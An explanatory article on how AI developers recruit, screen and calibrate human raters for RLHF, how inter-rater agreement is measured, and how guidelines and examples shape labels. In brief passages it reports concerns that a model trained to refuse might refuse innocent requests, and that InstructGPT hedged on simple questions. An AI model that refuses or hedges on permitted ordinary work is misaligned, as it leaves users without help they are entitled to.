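# Rater training, calibration rounds and drift in annotation campaigns

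## What raters are hired to do and how their agreement is measured

Rater training teaches paid judges to apply the same standard. Examination boards train the people who mark essays, and computational linguists train the people who label their sentences. AI developers now train very large workforces to read pairs of chatbot answers and record which is better, then use these records to train the chatbot further.

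People who do this work are called raters, and those on one project form its pool. Their written instructions are the guideline. A campaign is the whole project, from recruitment to the last label. Raters often disagree, and developers try to reduce the disagreement with calibration rounds, in which raters label the same items separately, compare answers, discuss where they differ and try again. Judgments may also drift, meaning they change over time even though the items and the guideline stay the same.

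Rater pools can be very large. Some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Google has as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms, according to an outside estimate printed in The Nation (2025).

### From recruitment to delivery

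A developer often buys its labels from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. Lambert describes this arrangement in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer and vendor sign a contract and agree on a guideline, usually an intricate document full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000. The first weeks go to further calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. Delays are a problem because labels are most useful when they compare answers from the model now in training or a closely related one, and the developer may have already replaced that model by the time a late batch arrives.

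Raters see much less of the plan. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on people who train AI, follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content marketing work to automation. Her recruiter was Mercor, a vendor that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. An AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé. She signed a contract, accepted a background check and monitoring software, and joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for those answers. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer, to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed.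 One rater's experience can't represent the industry, but hers was very different from six orderly weeks, and it suggests how quickly some raters have to learn a standard.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe the fixed routine that raters follow in a recent OpenAI campaign. Raters pick a task from a dashboard, read a real user's prompt and summarize what they think the user wants. They then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. Under one guideline, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters also check that the answers don't flatter the user or present the chatbot as a person.

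Suppose a user asks for an email telling her landlord that she will move out next month. In three sentences, Answer A gives the date, requests an inspection and asks about the deposit. Answer B contains the same facts but opens by thanking the landlord for four pleasant years and offers to help show the flat to new tenants. A rater who likes plain business letters picks A, while another who thinks a friendly tenant gets her deposit back sooner picks B. Neither has made a mistake unless the guideline specifies how warm the email should be.

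Many campaigns also ask raters how strongly they prefer the chosen answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents one such dataset, published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, in unusual detail. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on it for two vendors. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer through "slightly better" to "much better" for the other. The scale had no tie, but raters could reject both answers. Each rater also justified their judgment in one or two sentences.

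Some raters don't do the work as asked. OpenAI's vendors employ reviewers who check other raters' output for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or suspicious speed, and two of Cox's sources said raters had lost their jobs for using AI. Another rater, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A reviewer reading one file at a time could easily miss a random choice between two decent emails. Comparing several raters' choices on the same pairs is more likely to reveal it, which is one practical reason to measure agreement.

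### How choices train a reward model

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. These comparisons cover only the answers raters saw, so developers use them to train a reward model that can score new ones. The reward model is a second AI model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

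The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Give answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 0.73, and with a two-point lead it is about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

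Training starts from pairs in which one answer is marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". For each pair, the computer calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer one point lower. The computer adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average penalty, and over many thousands of pairs the scores come to reproduce the raters' choices. Finer shades of opinion are mostly lost. Lambert explains that this method requires only pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

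Under this formula, training that makes raters agree more also widens the gap in reward between two responses. If 60 percent of a large pool of raters choose A from the two landlord emails, the best-fitting score difference is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. If calibration rounds raise that share to 90 percent, the best-fitting difference rises to about 2.2, although the emails are the same. The larger gap pushes the chatbot more strongly toward short emails.

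The formula has no term for who made the choice or what that person had learned beforehand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes among the model's assumptions that there are no rater effects and that a single number can sum up a preference, and adds that practice often violates the model's assumptions. A habit specific to one vendor's pool of raters therefore enters the scores in the same way as a preference that nearly everyone shares.

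### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is a percentage, but a percentage flatters the raters, because two people who chose without reading would still match some of the time. Most measures therefore correct for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters who label the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives it as

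$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $P_e$ is the share to expect by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce, and negative when they match less often than that.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. Both choose A on 45 pairs and B on 35. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater choosing A on 10 of them.

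| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The observed agreement is (45 + 35)/100, or 0.80. Each rater chose A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent. Two raters choosing at random in those proportions would both choose A with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both choose B with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.505. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.60, which means the raters' agreement is roughly 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

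The correction depends heavily on how lopsided the labels are. Suppose the same two raters had agreed on A 78 times and on B only twice, again with 20 disagreements split evenly. They still agree on 80 pairs, but each now chooses A 88 percent of the time, so chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. This matters in campaigns where one label is rare, such as when raters look for a few dangerous answers among thousands of harmless ones. James notes that researchers have proposed cutoffs for calling a kappa "moderate" or "substantial", but that none is universally accepted.

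Campaign reports often use two measures related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels, regardless of which labels the raters chose, so it gives 0.60 for both of the examples above.

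A coefficient also depends on which labels went into it. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the NVIDIA dataset, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed best with one another and dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart. They name this filtering as one cause of the high figure, along with strict recruitment and the removal of weak raters. Agreement among the 6,400 people who produced the dataset was surely lower than 0.89, because that figure describes only the labels left after filtering.

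Intra-rater agreement is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions, and researchers measure it far less often than agreement between raters. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 relevant ones that reported it. They also had 16 raters label 200 short texts, then label them again two weeks later. Different raters agreed on 66.7 percent of the labels, and raters repeated their own earlier label 74.2 percent of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary items. Because the two figures are close, a good part of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from individual raters labeling inconsistently, and inter-rater agreement alone can't show how much.

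### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is the consistency of the labels, rather than validity, which is whether the labels record what they should. James points out that raters can agree closely because a guideline is biased or too simple, and that low agreement may come from a question that really has more than one answer.

Suppose a developer wants raters to label the more accurate of two answers. A user asks how many days there are from 3 March to 1 April. One answer is a hesitant "probably 29", and the other is a flat "28". The correct number is 29, but two hurried raters don't count the days, and both choose the confident answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns of this tendency to reward confidence in a wrong answer. If the raters do the same on 100 such pairs, with the confident answer sometimes first and sometimes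 second, their kappa is 1 even though every label is wrong.

Someone can check the answer to a factual question by counting the days, but there is no similar check for the landlord emails. If the label should record the rater's own preference, two raters who disagree may both have given valid labels, and training them to agree may make the data more reliable but less valid. If the label should record what the developer wants its chatbot to do, the same training is instruction, and agreement is a fair sign that it worked.

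The NVIDIA dataset offers weak evidence that vendors can shape raters' judgments. Raters at Scale AI tended to call one answer plainly "better", while those at Translated, which handled the multilingual part, tended to call the answers nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. Because the two vendors' raters worked on different prompts, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

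The same uncertainty applies to any rise in agreement. Suppose a pool of raters splits evenly over the landlord emails, and after two weeks of calibration rounds nine in ten choose the short one. Discussion may have cleared away distractions, so that the raters now report a preference they had all along. Or they may have had no view until asked, and formed one on the spot from whatever the question made salient, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Or they may have picked up a convention, a way of judging that each follows because the others do. Kappa would rise by the same amount in every case, so it can't show which of these happened.

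## How raters are selected

Developers can raise agreement before the first calibration round by choosing whom to hire. Most of the screening tests they have described measure how often an applicant makes the same choices as the developer's own researchers. Some also assess writing ability, and in recent projects developers increasingly ask for degrees or work experience.

### Screening tests from 2020 to 2023

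OpenAI adopted agreement tests after raters in an earlier project rewarded summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor, and the model learned to write more of them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore defined a good summary as one they would judge good themselves. They hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons on their own.

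OpenAI started new raters on a paid trial in which they all compared summaries of the same Reddit posts. On some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the weakest performers. A rater could pass by already sharing the researchers' judgment or by learning it during the trial.

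On one subset of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error two points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error four points). The difference may be noise, but raters agreed with researchers about as often as another researcher would. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another on 72 percent of pairs.

These rates also depended heavily on how hard the pairs were to compare. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest. A pass mark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test items were.

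*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to requests of almost any kind. About 40 contractors from the freelancing platform Upwork and from Scale AI supplied the labels for its model, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could collectively cover many groups but couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria.

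The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flags and rankings and a score of 6 for writing, and made the final choice subjectively. Most of this process favors people who judge or write as the researchers would. The question about cultural groups favors people who have broad knowledge, or are at least confident that they do.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them, and kept their labels out of the training data. These held-out raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened raters. The gap is a good reason not to assume that screened raters agree more, though it doesn't prove that screening lowers agreement, because the two groups may have judged different items. The held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, about as often as the screened raters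 did, so screening may matter little when one model is much better than the other.

In another experiment, the researchers split their screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by the raters they were trained on and 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models hadn't merely learned the habits of particular people. But all the raters had passed the same screening, so the experiment couldn't detect preferences that the screening had removed.

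Anthropic was much less strict when it collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its raters, most of them from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and started interesting discussions would also be good judges. They read conversations by the roughly 20 most prolific raters, who had produced about 80 percent of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They didn't select raters on agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped a large and diverse dataset would be as useful for the effort involved as a smaller one they had checked more thoroughly.

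Anthropic's researchers later found that the raters agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time. Assuming both answers are equally likely to win, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 77 percent agreement in the summary project. Open-ended conversations are probably harder to judge than short summaries, so looser selection may explain only part of the gap. Raters still preferred the answers of a chatbot trained on the data to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though the researchers advise treating this result with caution. Raters also often preferred answers containing broken web links, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

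Meta, by contrast, put its applicants through four tests, which it describes in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chatbot models.

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Three timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90 percent on the first section, then an average score of 4 on the others |
| Sensitive topics and ranking | 42 questions, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of answers, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
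| Answer quality | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average score above 4 |

The language test measures skills that a rater needs whatever their opinions, while the quality test explicitly measures whether a rater shares the preferences of Meta's team. The quality test's pass mark of 27 out of 31 is demanding. If the questions are independent, someone who agrees with the team 90 percent of the time would pass on about 81 percent of attempts. Someone who agrees 73 percent of the time, as OpenAI's researchers did with each other, would pass on about 5 percent. Meta's questions were presumably more clear-cut than OpenAI's pairs of summaries, since otherwise hardly anyone would have passed.

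### Specialist raters and what developers disclose

More recent projects often select raters by profession. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable check for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work, according to 凤凰网. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor began as a site that matched engineers with technology companies, and changed its business when AI developers kept asking for experts.

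For the NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues report that raters needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual prompts. The requirements were lower for general prompts, which made up 46 percent of the dataset. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was almost the same for general prompts (0.896), science (0.894) and code (0.897), and lower for multilingual prompts (0.857). Stricter requirements evidently didn't produce higher agreement than on general prompts, but the specialist prompts may have been harder, and the researchers had already filtered out large disagreements.

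The requirements may also have changed where raters came from. About 57 percent of the raters for general prompts were in the United States. For code, 25 percent were in the United States, 20 percent in India and 15 percent in Egypt. If programmers in different countries have different habits, such as how many comments they write in their code, the choice of raters affects which habits the reward model learns.

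OpenAI has used specialists to test its models as well. In *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation built from real work tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average, and they agreed 71 percent of the time, close to the figure for InstructGPT's contractors. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the specialists still disagreed often despite their expertise and the time they took.

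For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test grades answers to 5,000 conversations against 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote, so choosing the physicians also meant choosing who set the standard. Their number and range of experience are reassuring about their qualifications, but we can't infer from these how far two of the physicians would agree on what a good answer should contain.

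Much less is public about the raters whose choices train models than about the raters for GDPval and HealthBench, which evaluate models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert writes in *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides, that developers normally keep their instructions to raters private too, so outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects what its raters were supposed to reward.

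*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which tracks what AI companies disclose, reports that every company it assessed in 2023 was opaque about data labor. Some of the new information in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no human labor to create training data. The pass marks for InstructGPT and Llama 2 are several years old, but they remain unusually detailed public evidence of how large developers choose raters.

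### How a pass mark raises agreement

Suppose 1,000 people apply to rate pairs of answers. Of these, 400 are like-minded applicants, who agree with the researchers on 80 percent of items. The other 600 agree with them on 55 percent. Everyone takes a test of 20 items, and the pass mark is 15. If an applicant agrees with the researchers with probability $p$ on each item, independently of the other items, the chance of passing is

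$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

The pass rate is about 80 percent when $p$ is 0.80 and about 6 percent when $p$ is 0.55. Around 322 like-minded applicants and 33 others pass, so like-minded people go from 40 percent of applicants to about 91 percent of those who pass.

Selection raises both agreement with the researchers and agreement between raters, without changing any rater's judgments. Average agreement with the researchers is 65 percent among applicants and about 78 percent among the people hired. If each item has two options and raters depart from the researchers' choices independently of each other, two random applicants agree on about 55 percent of items and two random hires on about 65 percent.

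A developer that measures agreement only after hiring can't tell how much of it comes from selection. The 77 percent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues report could come from choosing people who already agreed with the researchers, from feedback during the trial, or from later firings. To separate these causes, a developer would have to publish how often all applicants agreed with the researchers on their first attempt, before any feedback, and then follow the same people through the project.

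The selection effect also changes what the chatbot learns. If the researchers think an email to a landlord should be short and businesslike, most applicants who prefer a friendly one will fail the test. The reward model will then favor short emails, even if most applicants preferred friendly ones.

### Carelessness and different preferences

Developers do have good reasons to screen raters. Some applicants don't read the answers, and others can't tell whether a piece of code works. The rater who admitted to Cox that they chose at random would add only noise. Anthropic's researchers tried a broader, international group of Mechanical Turk workers and found the quality considerably lower, although they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study. Wang and colleagues likewise blame some of the poor data in early public datasets on crowdworkers and volunteers whose work received little checking.

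Selecting raters more strictly for agreement doesn't always improve the model, though. Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with others, and their reward model didn't improve. Dropping labels that raters had given with low confidence made it worse. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also found that a reward model trained on examples with a range of agreement levels led to better summaries. Both studies were about summarization, and OpenAI's raters had already passed an entry test, so the results don't show that a developer could skip that test.

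A single agreement score doesn't distinguish careless applicants from careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'. An applicant who clicks at random on 20 pairs will match the researchers on about 10, and one who reads every email carefully but prefers a warmer tone might match them on 11, so both fail.

A test can separate careless applicants from those with different taste if some of its items have answers that anyone can check. An applicant who says that there are 28 days from 3 March to 1 April has made a mistake, whatever their taste in emails. The test can also repeat a few pairs of emails later, with the order reversed. A person with a steady preference will usually choose the same email again, while someone clicking at random will do so only about half the time, and someone who always picks the email on the left will choose the other one. The developer shouldn't expect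 perfect consistency, since the raters Abercrombie and colleagues tested often contradicted their own earlier labels.

The developer could also compare the rejected applicants' answers with each other. Applicants who clicked at random would agree on about half of the pairs, but those who all prefer friendly emails would agree much more often. Asking for reasons would also help, because an applicant who writes that the tenant should stay on good terms with her landlord until she gets her deposit back has plainly read the email.

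Wang and colleagues faced the same ambiguity after hiring. They reasoned that large disagreement on a pair meant either that the question was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. They filtered out these pairs without determining which explanation applied to each.

A company that wants raters to apply its own rules for sensitive topics can reasonably reject an applicant who keeps departing from them, and it may not need to know whether the cause is carelessness or conviction. But if it intends to describe the labels as human preferences, it needs to know how many rejected applicants read carefully and preferred the other answer.

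## What written guidelines ask raters to judge

A developer can ask raters to choose the answer they prefer, the one the user would prefer, or the one that better satisfies a set of rules. The same rater can correctly label the same pair differently depending on which instruction they are given.

Suppose the user who wants an email to her landlord mentions that they are good friends. A rater who likes plain business letters picks the short email, A, when judging by her own taste. When predicting what the user would like, she picks the friendlier B, because a curt note might seem cold to a friend. If the guideline forbids the chatbot from making offers on a user's behalf, she has to pick A, because B offers to help show the flat to new tenants, which the user never mentioned. The reward model receives only the label, not the rater's two unrelated reasons for choosing A.

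These instructions also differ in what counts as a mistake. A rater who reports her own preference can hardly be wrong unless she misread the emails. A prediction about the user can be wrong, but the user is rarely there to correct it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with InstructGPT, whose raters had to infer what the prompt writers, mostly OpenAI's customers, intended. When raters apply rules, a reviewer can often settle a dispute by pointing to the relevant rule.

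Guidelines often mix these instructions. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document for the vendor's clients, presents the project as a way to learn which responses "people prefer", but tells raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. In one version of the task, raters write the prompts themselves, so they don't have to guess what the user wants.

OpenAI's guideline for evaluating InstructGPT combined three kinds of judgment. Raters inferred the user's intention and applied detailed rules about helpful, truthful and harmless answers. In borderline cases that the rules didn't settle, they relied on personal preference, considering which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the same task.

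### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that anyone collecting labels should decide in advance whether to encourage raters' own opinions. In descriptive annotation, raters give their personal judgments, and the dataset works like a detailed survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one belief set out in the guideline, and the dataset can be used to train a model to apply it consistently. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Asking raters what the user would prefer doesn't fit neatly into either category, because they are reporting someone else's opinion.

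Disagreement in a prescriptive campaign is a sign that a rater has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate. In a descriptive campaign, it may be what the researcher hoped to measure, although it can be hard to distinguish from error. Descriptive campaigns also need many raters per item if the labels are to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that recruited 641 raters but had them judge only 15 texts. The NVIDIA dataset has three to five raters per pair, which is far too few to show how opinion divides on a particular pair.

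The researchers also reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and found some that fit neither approach. In one dataset, raters had 11 specific criteria, but for one of these they had to decide for themselves whether a post's hashtag was "problematic". Röttger and colleagues argue that such datasets capture neither the range of opinion nor a single consistent policy.

They also tested how much the instruction matters. They recruited 60 raters in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. All 60 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so they expected plenty of disagreement.

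| Group | Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9 percent | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply detailed criteria and disregard your own feelings | 93.7 percent | 0.78 |
| Control | Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5 percent | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, is low in the descriptive group because the raters used one of the two labels much more often than the other. The two figures together imply that they chose that label about 80 percent of the time.

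Raters in the control group had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but were told only that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group. They agreed no more often than raters giving personal opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that the control raters relied on their own views. The detailed criteria probably explain most of the higher agreement in the prescriptive group. But raters in that group were also explicitly told to disregard their feelings, and the control group wasn't, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

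The higher agreement doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. The groups contained different people, and nobody asked the prescriptive raters what they personally found hateful. Suppose 12 of 20 raters find a post hateful. If they all report their own views, about half of all pairs agree. If a rule plainly covers the post, all 20 can label it hateful, even though eight still think it isn't. To find out whether applying the rules changes opinions, researchers would have to ask the same people for their personal views before and after.

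### Rules that decide between answers

In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training labels, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the order changed because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers really cared about.

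Suppose a user asks how much notice she has to give her landlord. One answer gives a complete moving schedule that assumes one month's notice, which may be wrong for her. The other gives no schedule and tells her to check her contract and the local law. A rater could properly choose the schedule in training and the cautious answer in the evaluation. The evaluation rules made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not on high-stakes subjects such as legal advice, so the rater would still choose the cautious answer.

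The InstructGPT researchers put harmlessness second during training because putting it first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they worried that it would start refusing innocent ones too. They also thought that the right level of caution varied between applications. The trained model followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which the researchers describe as perhaps its greatest limitation.

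OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and its researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. However, the screened raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of those pairs were probably too close to call, but two raters can also find the same instructions clear and understand them differently.

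Guidelines on sensitive topics can be much more detailed. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page safety guideline, last updated on July 16, 2024, from Surge AI, a vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI.

Many of its rules settle cases that thoughtful raters could decide either way. A chatbot should refuse to tell a user how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how people do so. It may tell an inoffensive joke about a minority, but not write an essay accusing that minority of pushing an agenda. The guideline prohibits all medical advice, so a rater has to favor a referral to a professional, even over advice she knows is sound. Raters must also mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety, whatever they think of the risk. The 83-page guideline still leaves gaps. Futurism points out that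 "illegal" is a vague standard for a chatbot's answers, because laws differ between countries.

According to the guideline's introduction, most of the recent changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. Some answers that raters had correctly marked as unsafe would therefore be acceptable under the new version, even if no rater had changed their mind. Surge AI also warned raters that they might be misreading the rules if they were marking answers as unsafe that they personally considered fine. This warning gives a permissive rater, but not a cautious one, a reason to reconsider a strict reading. The two could therefore label the same answer differently because of their own opinions, which the guideline is supposed to replace with rules.

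Surge AI took the document down after Inc. contacted it. The company said the guideline was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that the examples were intentionally provocative. The 2024 date shows that someone was still editing it a year before the article appeared. Inc. describes it as guidance for contract workers, but doesn't name any chatbot trained using it.

According to Röttger and colleagues, one advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that outsiders can read the chosen belief and object to it. For example, once the Surge AI document was public, Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labor, criticized its rule on AI takeover as "techno-solutionist". But outsiders may see such rules only by accident or through a leak. Reuters obtained a Meta document with more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should accept from a chatbot.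 Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, understands why Meta kept it confidential but would like AI developers to be more open about these decisions.

### Examples that people copy

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as rules, and people may copy features of the examples that nobody meant to recommend. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this instruction bias. They studied 14 datasets used to test language models, most of them made up of questions that crowd workers had written after reading a task description and a few examples. On average, the most common wording in a dataset's examples appeared in about 73 percent of those examples and 61 percent of the items that workers wrote.

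One of the datasets, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time. All three example questions about the length of events contained "how long", as did about 88 percent of the questions that workers wrote. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell who or what a passage refers to, questions such as "What is the name of..." made up 36 percent of the examples but nearly 60 percent of the dataset.

Some of the repeated wording does seem to be a natural way to ask, but the examples in the instructions add a good deal to it. Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without examples. For MC-TACO, the students used "how long" in 68 percent of questions when they had examples and 38 percent when they didn't. For Quoref, the common wording fell from 32 percent with examples to 8 percent without. The test was very small, and graduate students may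 not behave like crowd workers.

Copying can also limit what a model learns. On seven of the datasets, the researchers trained models only on items with the common wording. The smaller models averaged 55.9 points out of 100 on test items with that wording and 42.2 on those without it.

This evidence all comes from people writing text, so it applies most directly to campaigns like Katya's, where raters write prompts and ideal answers. Raters who compare answers might be influenced similarly. If every good email in a guideline is three sentences long, they may start to reward short emails even if no rule mentions length. Parmar and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend giving each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. Adding more examples alone may not help, because several datasets in which workers exaggerated the common wording already had relatively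 many.

### Authors who change their minds

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) notes that writing a complete guideline before hiring raters is often prohibitively difficult, even for concepts that seem simple. One reason is that developers often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen many examples. Raters then interpret the gaps in the guideline differently, and stricter screening doesn't solve the problem, because the raters are doing honest work.

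Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" may work confidently until they reach a lion or a poster of a cat. They then have to make a decision they hadn't anticipated, and some of their earlier labels may no longer fit it. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*.

To see how common this is, the researchers had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. In a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports that the experts repeated their earlier label 81.7 percent of the time on average, so a typical expert changed about 37 labels. For six of the nine, the changes went more in one direction than the other by a statistically significant margin. With 37 changes between two labels, a split of 25 to 12 would be significant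 at the usual 5 percent level. Careless mistakes should move about as many pages into a category as out of it. Most of these experts therefore seem to have changed their standards, although the experiment can't show whether they did so while labeling or during the four weeks in between.

Kulesza and colleagues also built a tool that lets people sort items into named groups, such as "lions" or "cat posters", and move a whole group if they change their minds. People revised their labels more often with this tool than with an ordinary one, but their labels were more consistent. Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, because someone who settles a difficult question late has to correct their earlier labels.

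In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that the same thing happens when people judge the output of AI models, and named it criteria drift. They observed nine professionals using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to identify and describe well-known people and things in 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad and see how well the automatic checks matched their marks.

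Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Their standard had moved toward what the model was already producing. If guideline writers do the same, a weak model could lower the standard that raters use to train the next one.

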